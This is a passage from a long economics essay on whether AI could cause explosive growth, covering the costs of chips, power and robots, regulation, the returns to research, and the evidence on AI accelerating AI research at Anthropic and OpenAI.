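Chip production is growing fast enough to change this soon. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock kept growing at that rate, it could run 3.6 billion AI workers in five to six years. Sales growth has already slowed from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

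Growth in computing power, measured in operations per second, may understate the growth of the AI workforce. Epoch AI also measures how much work the chips can do when they run AI agents, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as speed. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The largest cloud companies had already quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4, which they could do because AI was a small part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek note that information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP, so chipmakers can still draw money, materials and workers from the rest of the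 economy. Once AI workers absorbed most of the world's investment, their number could grow only as fast as the economy's savings and falling chip prices allowed. The recent growth of chip sales is therefore a good guide to how quickly the AI workforce could grow at first, but not to how fast an automated economy would grow.

AI workers would also need far more electricity. Existing AI chips draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting other data center equipment. New Carlisle has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or about one kilowatt per AI worker. At that rate, 3.6 billion AI workers would use about 3,500 gigawatts, roughly as much as the world generates today. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so companies have found power for individual projects. Doubling the world's electricity supply is a much larger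 job, and it still needs people to build the power stations and lines.

### Robots

The AI worker in the threshold calculation is a computer program, and none of these costs includes a robot body. But people or robots have to build the chip factories and power stations. If AI can't do that physical work, the AI workforce can't reproduce itself, and the human builders become one of the weak links that limit growth.

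Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2015 estimate of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot system. If every AI worker needed one, the cost per worker would rise from $31,000 to $131,000, and the economy would have to invest 91% of its output to grow by 30% a year even if nothing wore out. Many AI workers would need no robot, one robot can work several shifts, and mass production should make robots cheaper. But a welding robot does one job in a fixed place, and a machine that could wire a house might cost much more.

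Trammell and Korinek wrote in 2025 that robotics was progressing more slowly than AI for cognitive tasks. They examined the supply chains for robots and computers and found little sign that these industries were beginning to expand by themselves in the way a growth explosion would require. So the low price of AI workers is much stronger evidence about office work than about construction, and the speed of the whole process depends on both.

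### Regulation

Governments could slow the growth in AI workers by making them more expensive or less attractive to invest in. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, a tax that doubled the cost of an AI worker would raise the saving rate needed for 30% growth by 62%. Governments could also restrict large training runs, limit the data that developers may use, or require human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals, so that people would still do some tasks however cheap AI became.

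Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability that regulation will prevent explosive growth between 10% and 33%. Any country that held back would give up enormous wealth and perhaps military power, so they expect agreements between governments to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also point to England, which from the 1780s banned skilled workers from emigrating and merchants from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s.

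The comparison is imperfect, because England was trying to stop other countries from using its machines, not to limit their use at home. Blueprints were also easy to smuggle, whereas a data center that uses a gigawatt of electricity is easy to find. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the size of such sites makes AI easier to regulate for now, though they expect this advantage to fade as better software reduces the computing power AI needs. But an economy adding billions of AI workers needs many data centers and power stations, however efficient each worker is, and a government could refuse permission to build them.

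## How quickly research gets harder, and what past data can reveal

The cost of AI workers largely determines how fast an automated economy grows at first. How much growth speeds up after that depends on what the economy gets from its research. Most calculations so far have put the returns to research, λ/β, at about a third. That ratio helps show whether growth would explode, but it is much less useful for predicting how long an explosion would take. Two economies with the same λ/β can respond very differently to a sudden, large increase in AI researchers.

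### Measuring how hard research has become

The estimate of a third comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of research costs across the American economy by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They measured research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers once improved a product by 10% a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so the count also reflects money spent on equipment. For the economy as a whole, they measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor don't explain.

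American research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year, mostly because research effort grew many times over while technology improved no faster than before. Bloom and colleagues compared this decline with the growth of technology and found that each 1% advance in technology made researchers about 3.1% less productive. If λ is 1, then β is 3.1 and the returns to research are 1 ÷ 3.1, or 0.32.

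By contrast, semiconductors are the study's best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their returns to research are unusually high. Over four decades, transistor density doubled every two years, rising about a million-fold, while the research effort needed to keep it doubling rose only 18-fold. The research workforce grew about a fifth as fast as density, so λ/β is about 5.

Trammell and Korinek point out that this figure assumes chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries. If some of the progress came from better lasers or chemicals that other firms developed, the returns to the chip industry's own research are lower. The figure also measures the number of transistors, not how much they raise their users' productivity.

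The disagreement about whether ideas are getting harder to find is partly about what counts as steady progress. An OECD essay gives the example of American corn yields, which rose from about 100 bushels an acre in 1980 to about 150 in 2008. Research effort stayed roughly constant, and so did the annual gain of about 1.5 bushels, so ideas did not get harder to find if progress is measured in bushels. But Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and by that measure ideas did get harder to find, because the same annual gain fell from 1.5% of the yield to 1%.

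Both descriptions lead to the same growth equation. Yields rose by half while their growth rate fell by a third, which means that β is 1. Because research effort hardly changed, we can infer β from these data without any assumption about λ, which is rarely possible, but we can't infer anything about λ itself.

Another objection is that research still produces as many ideas as ever, but the ideas produce less growth. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a study that tracked the patents of American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and firms whose patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in labor productivity. Patents are a poor measure of technology, though, as Herzer found. Even if the study is right about ideas, a forecast of output depends on how much growth research brings, and for the whole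 economy that has clearly fallen. The study matters more for what AI researchers could change, since they might produce many inventions and still leave growth limited by whatever keeps firms from turning inventions into output.

### Two economies with the same ratio

In most fields, research effort has grown fairly steadily, and steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. When growth is steady, the gain from having more researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research, so

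λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of R

If research input grows by 3% a year and technology by 1%, λ/β is one third. A λ of 1 with a β of 3 and a λ of 0.1 with a β of 0.3 both fit these data perfectly, and another century of steady growth wouldn't distinguish them. Bloom and colleagues can calculate β separately only because they set λ at 1.

In the pair with a λ of 1, researchers work well in parallel, but every discovery makes the next one much harder. In the pair with a λ of 0.1, extra researchers mostly duplicate one another's work or wait for earlier results, but discoveries do little to make later ones harder. This second economy is close to Young's, in which enlarging a research team barely speeds up progress.

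Suppose research input suddenly jumps to 100 times its old trend and then continues to grow by 3% a year. With λ at 1, technology at first grows 100 times as fast as before, or by 100% a year. With λ at 0.1, it at first grows only 1.6 times as fast, since 100^0.1 is about 1.6. The table shows how far technology has risen above its old path in each case.

| Time since the jump in research | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.1, β = 0.3 |
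|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 58% higher | 0.6% higher |
| 10 years | 3.0 times as high | 6% higher |
| 100 years | 4.6 times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| Eventually | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |

Both economies eventually grow by the same factor, 100^(1/3) or about 4.6, because the eventual gain depends only on the ratio. The first achieves most of that gain within a few decades, while the second has achieved less than half of it after several generations.

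Past changes in research growth have been too small to separate the two exponents. If research input grew by 6% a year for a decade instead of 3%, technology would be growing by 1.29% a year at the end with a λ of 1, and by 1.03% with a λ of 0.1. Measured productivity growth often moves by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, so a difference of a quarter of a point is easy to miss. Research can also take years to affect productivity, and the delay varies. No country has ever had a hundredfold jump in research input, which would separate the exponents quickly.

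### 27 years or 87

The same uncertainty affects forecasts of full automation. Suppose AI can do all work, so output is technology (A) times capital (K), and the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. The growth rate of output, x, is then the growth rate of technology plus the growth rate of capital.

Each 1% advance in technology makes the capital stock grow 1% faster than it did before, because every machine now produces 1% more and the economy invests a fixed share of what they produce. (This ignores wear.) The growth rate of technology changes for two reasons. More research input raises it at a rate of λ times x, while growing difficulty lowers it at a rate of β times the growth of A. In the long run, technology growth and output growth speed up in step, which requires

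λ × x − β × growth of A = growth of A

so that

growth of A = [λ/(1 + β)] × x

Since output growth rises by 1% of itself for each 1% advance in technology, it follows that

dx/dt = [λ/(1 + β)] × x²

The left-hand side is how much the growth rate rises each year. The fraction in brackets is 1/4 when λ is 1 and β is 3, but only 1/13 when they are 0.1 and 0.3. Solving the equation gives the time that growth takes to rise from one rate to another:

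years = (1/starting rate − 1/final rate) × (1 + β)/λ

From 10% to 30%, the first term is 10 − 3.33, or 6.67. Multiplying by 4 gives about 27 years, and multiplying by 13 gives about 87.

Output growth starts at 10% a year in both cases. By the time it reaches 30%, the first economy has grown 81-fold and the second about 1.6 million-fold. At today's energy use per unit of output, the second would then need roughly 300 times as much energy as sunlight brings to the earth's surface, so it would almost certainly reach some physical limit first. Although its equations lead to infinite output, it might never grow by 30% a year unless it started close to that rate.

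The ratio λ/β still helps determine whether growth accelerates without end. When α is below 1, perhaps because land is scarce, growth is hyperbolic only if λ/β + α is above 1, and the result is the same for both economies. The separate values of λ and β determine how long the acceleration takes, so an economist could know the ratio exactly and still be wrong by 60 years about when growth becomes explosive.

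### Automating only research

If AI can do research but people still have to do the work in production, λ/β becomes much more important. Output is then limited by the number of workers and the technology they use, so it is roughly proportional to A × L. The economy can buy computing power for research in proportion to its output. Trammell and Korinek substitute this into the research equation:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × (A × L)^λ

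Technology now appears twice. Each advance makes research harder, as before, but it also pays for more AI researchers.

To see how much this second effect adds, suppose that λ/β is one third and the population rises by 1%. Output and research input also rise by 1%, which eventually raises technology by a third of a percent. Better technology then raises output and research input by another third of a percent, which raises technology by a ninth of a percent, and so on:

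1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2

With human researchers there is only the first round, so technology grows a third as fast as the population. With AI researchers, it grows half as fast as the population. If the population stops growing, technology growth fades to zero in either case.

The rounds get smaller because the ratio is below 1. At 1, every round is as large as the last, and a constant population can sustain exponential growth. Above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth is hyperbolic, even though people still do all the production work.

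The ratio λ/β could well be higher for AI researchers than for people. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. Some of the decline in research productivity would then be due to less able researchers rather than a shortage of good ideas. AI developers could avoid this problem by running many copies of their best system. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that λ/β would be about three fifths without the decline in ability. Once AI did all the research, technology would then grow 1.5 times as fast as the population, rather than a third as fast, but growth would still not explode.

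Automated research could still produce a dramatic burst of progress. According to Trammell and Korinek, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if software matched the brain's abilities and efficiency. That is about the number of human researchers today. The capacity of these chips has been doubling about every ten months, and after five more years at that pace it would be 64 times larger.

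The size of the burst depends on λ. Suppose technology has been growing by 1% a year, and all of these chips are put to work on research. If λ is 1 and β is 3, technology would be growing by almost 20% a year after five years. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.3, it would be growing by only 1.5%. Either way, the burst would eventually fade, because people would have to build the additional chips and the number of people is limited.

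Trammell and Korinek suggest the fading might never happen in practice. Machines that can do all the work in production are possible in principle, and a burst of research would bring them closer. If AI researchers developed such machines before progress slowed, the economy would move straight from automated research to full automation. This seems quite likely if λ is high. If λ is low, research would speed up so little that these machines might not be invented much sooner than they would have been anyway.

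### Loops between software, hardware and output

AI research and chip design seem to have much higher returns than most other research, and they also determine how many AI researchers an economy can run. A single value of λ/β for the whole economy hides this difference in returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides research into sectors, where progress in one can help research in others. Its model is semi-endogenous, so research gets harder in every sector.

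The quantity of AI labor in such a model depends on how efficiently software uses computing power, how much computing power a dollar of hardware provides, and how much the economy spends on hardware. Better software and hardware therefore give all research sectors more AI researchers. General research (research on everything else) raises output, as do AI workers in production, and higher output pays for more hardware. Davidson and colleagues call the loops among research sectors "technological feedback" and the loop through output "economic feedback."

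A simplified calculation shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI labor rises by 1% and AI does all the tasks in every sector. The returns to research are about 1 in software, 5 in hardware and 0.32 in general research. Machines and other ordinary capital earn a third of income, so each 1% rise in output leads to more investment, which eventually brings the total rise to 1.5%.

| Sector | Direct effect of 1% more AI labor | Further rise in AI labor |
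|---|---|---|
| Software research | Software becomes 1% more efficient | 1% |
| Hardware research | Hardware becomes 5% more efficient | 5% |
| General research | Technology improves by 0.32%, and output rises by 0.48% after investment | 0.48% |
| Production | Output rises by two thirds of a percent at once, and by 1% after investment | 1% |

Altogether, 1% more AI labor leads to a further 7.48%. If AI does only some of the tasks in a sector, its effect there shrinks in proportion. Writing f for the share that AI does in each sector, growth is explosive, in the sense of hyperbolic, if

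1 × f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.48 × f(general research) + 1 × f(production) > 1

When the sum is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and growth fades unless the population grows.

In Davidson and colleagues' work, if AI does the same share of tasks, f, everywhere, the condition is 7.48 × f > 1, so the threshold is 13%. If AI works only on software and hardware research, the condition is 6 × f > 1 and the threshold is 17%. If it works only on hardware research, the threshold is 20%. These shares include only tasks that AI takes over from people, not work that ordinary machines already do.

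These percentages are surprisingly low, mostly because of the returns of 5 in hardware. Without the software and hardware loops, the condition would be 1.48 × f > 1, and AI would have to do 68% of the tasks in both general research and production. If the true returns in hardware were 1, perhaps because much of the improvement in chips came from other industries, the threshold for all sectors together would rise from 13% to 29%. The threshold for software and hardware research would be 50%, and automating hardware research completely would not be enough by itself.

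Even after a threshold is passed, growth may speed up too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose λ is 1 in every sector, AI labor is doubling every year, and the economy is already on its long-run path. If AI does 14% of tasks everywhere, just above the threshold, the growth rate of AI labor takes about a century to double. If AI does 20%, it takes about nine years. With a λ of 0.1 and the same returns to research, both would take ten times as long. The thresholds therefore have the same weakness as the economy-wide estimate, because they depend on λ/β, but the speed of the acceleration also depends on λ itself.

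### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulated a scenario in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, with starting values based on recent trends in AI. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that its equations give infinite output by that date.

In the simplified condition, software research alone contributes 1 to the sum, which is exactly the threshold for explosive growth. Automating 5% of tasks in hardware research, general research and production adds 0.32. This small amount of automation raises the total to 1.32, so growth explodes.

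The date depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as on this total. If both were a tenth as large in every sector, the returns to research and the total would stay the same. But starting from the same growth rates, the economy would take ten times as long to follow the same path, so six years would become about sixty. Six years is also a short time for building things. A chip factory takes about two years to build, so there would be time for at most three generations.

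The main model also assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1, which is why automating a few tasks can have such a large effect. If AI increased the output of 13% of tasks a millionfold, total output would be about six times as high, and further increases would raise it without limit. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited output in those tasks would raise the total by only 15%. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, but the explosion then depends on the pace of automation rather than on a fixed threshold of 13% or 20%.

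The estimate of returns to software research is the weakest, because it compares two short and uncertain trends. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which found that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, meaning that efficiency has roughly doubled. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency, which suggests returns slightly above 1. But AI developers have also greatly increased the computing power they use for experiments. If efficiency doubles every year while total research input, including this computing power, quadruples, the returns are only one half.

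That would raise the threshold for automating all sectors equally only slightly, from 13% to 14%. The six-year scenario is much more sensitive. Its total would fall from 1.32 to 0.82, and the explosion would not happen. With 5% automation in the other sectors, the returns in software have to be above 0.68 for the explosion to happen.

Software research might also run short of information that computing power can't supply. Trammell and Korinek note that recent progress in AI owes a great deal to discovering how to learn from the text and images on the internet. Further progress may require information about what people learn on the job, which accumulates only as they do the work. If research can't easily do without that information, even a vast number of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to generate more of it. Software improvements could then no longer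 drive growth by themselves, and the pace of growth would depend on the slower loop through output.

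## Whether AI can speed up its own research without more computing power

AI research is the first field where companies use AI labor on a large scale, so it is the first place to see how a sudden rise in research input affects progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's AI model, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

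Software is also where growth could accelerate soonest, because a more efficient program lets existing chips run more AI researchers almost immediately, with no wait for new chip factories. Whether better software could accelerate growth without new hardware depends on the returns to software research and on how well AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

### The software feedback loop

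Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with an example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

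Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times for all the doublings add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point efficiency in the example becomes infinite.

Research gets harder in both cases. Each doubling also doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates only if the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two. This requires the returns to research, λ/β, to be above 1, the same threshold as in an economy that automates only its research. The value of 0.32 for American research as a whole would fall far short, so progress accelerates only if software research has much higher returns than most other research.

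Progress could still be very fast for a while with returns below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold within a year. If the returns are 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the whole series finishes in about 12 weeks. These figures assume λ is 1. If λ is 0.1 and the returns are still 3, the series takes about 22 months.

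### Estimating the returns

Eth and Davidson estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
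| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is their own rough calculation, and they advise particular caution about it. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition. Their estimate there, 1.4, counts only savings in the computing power needed to train a system. Later improvements, such as fine-tuning a trained model or giving it better tools, might double the returns, and new abilities that efficiency doesn't measure might double them again. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and the same researchers would probably have discovered less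 on fixed hardware.

The threshold of 1 lies in the middle of that range, so we can't tell from the estimate whether the loop would accelerate. Each adjustment is a judgment rather than a measurement, and each is about as large as the distance from the threshold to either end of the range. Eth and Davidson still consider a software explosion "at least decently likely" if AI can do all the research.

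Even the speed of past software progress is uncertain. Eth and Davidson think the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which is twice the rate Trammell and Korinek attribute to them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. But it also reports that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

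Growing hardware may also have produced some of what these studies count as software progress. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, in which new algorithms saved more computing power in larger models. On fixed hardware, the same discoveries would have saved less. Eth and Davidson raise the similar possibility that each generation of larger computers gave researchers new easy discoveries, which would stop appearing if the computers stopped growing.

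They have several replies. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also check experiments for mistakes before running them and stop the unpromising ones early. Training each new model also takes months, but Eth and Davidson expect developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model.

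All of these replies assume that clever researchers can partly make up for a lack of computing power.

### Whether AI labor can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far they can. In their model, research effort combines two inputs, the thinking that people or AI systems do and the computing power they use for experiments. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs. On fixed hardware, the condition for explosive growth in software depends on σ:

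- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as in the simple loop.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labor's exponent must be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier.

The last condition is hard to meet. When σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas were becoming easier to find, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

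The estimate of σ is based on the choices of four AI developers up to 2024: DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Over these years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms responded by using far more computing power per employee, they were probably able to substitute it for researchers' work.

In the basic version of the model, σ is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing power, firms use about six times as much computing power per employee. The loop could then accelerate if the returns to research were high enough.

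The alternative version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the firm's largest models. These models have grown so fast that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power has become cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

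The paper has only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. The weakest data concern research computing power, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They assumed that every firm in every year spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training, the ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

This assumption affects both results. In the version with large experiments, it holds the number of experiments constant. Once the regression accounts for training, only the number of employees is left to explain. A σ near zero then means little more than that hiring did not follow relative prices, and the employee counts include staff who do no research. In the basic version, the measure of research computing power is a third of training computing power. Firms had many reasons to expand training while chips were getting cheaper, so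 a strong association between training and chip prices doesn't show that firms were replacing people with computers.

Most changes to the sample make little difference. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently, the basic estimate falls to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, though 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

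A σ slightly below 1 would matter less than the three conditions suggest. If labor and computing power start with equal weight, unlimited AI labor could raise research effort about 300-fold at a σ of 0.89, but only twofold at a σ of 0.5. At 0.89, software progress could speed up greatly before the shortage of experiments stopped it.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The data in that study stop just before AI began to do much research. Later evidence comes mainly from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test results, training,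 staffing and the use of AI.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

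METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

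Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

### How much extra research the doubling required

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised the amount of research labor by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) estimates how much more. Its author works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on both its software and the computing power used to train it, so if only software sped up, it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power matter equally and σ is 1, doubling software progress takes four times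 as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times. Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about 12 times.

The employees' reports allow a rough estimate of λ, the exponent on labor, which could not be estimated from a century of steady growth. If 12 times as much labor makes software improve two to three times as fast, λ is between 0.28 and 0.44. The estimate would be somewhat higher if ideas became harder to find during the year, and lower if experiments also received more computing power.

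But people are poor judges of their own productivity. Kwa (2026), a note by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, instead uses the amount of new code that Anthropic's staff add each day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. If the true gain were threefold rather than twelvefold, the exponent on labor would be between 0.63 and 1. The Anthropic data are therefore compatible both with AI labor adding to progress almost one for one and with sharply diminishing returns to that labor.

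### More computing power or a new training method

AI may deserve less of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR ruled out the computing power used for training, which isn't the same as the computing power used for experiments. If AI gave researchers ten times as many ideas to test, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them much more computing power for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

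software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If labor and computing power rose by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to computing power.

The argument infers what Anthropic should have done, not what it did. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, the company would have added fewer, and AI's share would be higher. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as the Chinese news site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This makes it more plausible that software drove the progress, but it doesn't settle the matter because it doesn't show how many experiments came first.

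The division between labor and computing power is crucial for the software loop, because computing power would add no further growth if hardware were fixed. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would then accelerate only if the returns to research effort were above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, instead of above 1.

A different explanation is that Anthropic adopted a more productive method. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through problems step by step, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speed-up, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, so it may have gained from the same method a year later. The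 leading models are not improving four times as fast as before 2024, as they should be if AI assistance had added a further doubling.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this account. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI ability, and the data fit best with one steady trend for ordinary models and another, two to three times as fast, for reasoning models. Anthropic has also attributed at least one recent jump, that of its Claude Mythos model, to human effort, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model from spring 2026.

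METR's guess of 80% is about the present pace, not the original speed-up in late 2025, so nostalgebraist could be right about how the acceleration began but wrong about what sustains it. The evidence that might settle this is redacted.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of data, the pretraining loss of 13 language models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the pretraining loss is its average error on unfamiliar text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They add that standard scaling laws, which predict the loss from a model's size and training, would suggest a slowdown.

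The timing suggests an ordinary explanation for this rapid fall, although it looks much more dramatic than the change at Anthropic. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, the company could have applied a backlog of human discoveries and unused computing power within a few months. If so, the fall should end when the backlog runs out.

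The loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Broader indexes of OpenAI's models show no comparable break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until someone tests this explanation, a sevenfold change in the loss is weak evidence of any change in the growth of useful AI labor.

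### Experiments that would separate the explanations

We can learn very little from a year of faster progress about whether the software loop can sustain itself. Suppose AI does all software research on fixed hardware, efficiency doubles every six months at first, and λ is 0.4. Growth eventually slows toward zero if returns are 0.8 and accelerates without limit if they are 1.25, but after a year it is only about 12% slower or faster than at the start. METR's estimates of the pace at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, so a 12% change would be too small to detect.

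Companies could test the explanations, which predict different results, by changing one input at a time. One research group could keep the same hardware for a year but receive every new AI assistant, while another kept its old assistants but received more hardware.

| Main cause of the faster progress | Same hardware, new AI assistants | More hardware, old AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power for experiments | Slows toward the old pace | Stays fast |
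| More AI labor | Stays fast | Slows toward the old pace |
| A new training method | Stays fast until the method runs out | Stays fast until the method runs out |

If progress slowed sharply in both groups, labor and computing power would be poor substitutes, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, where σ is low. They plan to measure σ directly with randomized trials. Even without an experiment, a company could publish how much computing power its researchers use, separately from training and serving customers. This would replace the one-third ratio Whitfill and Wu had to assume and show whether Tadepalli is right about Anthropic. Anthropic has proposed that AI developers report how they allocate computing power and what share of research AI leads.

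One public contest, the nanogpt speedrun, already keeps part of the hardware fixed. Participants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips (METR 2026). By April 2026 AI agents had earned credit for four recent improvements, though METR warns that they may have learned some of the relevant ideas from their training data. Some of the contest's discoveries, such as the Muon training method, have been used in much larger models. But the rules fix only the hardware for the final run, so a participant with more chips can still try more ideas beforehand. To measure the returns on fixed hardware, the organizers would have to limit the computing power for those earlier experiments too.

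## What historical evidence can still add

A forecaster who can't tell which growth model is right can average the models' predictions, giving more weight to the more credible models. This makes it easier to see when observational equivalence matters.

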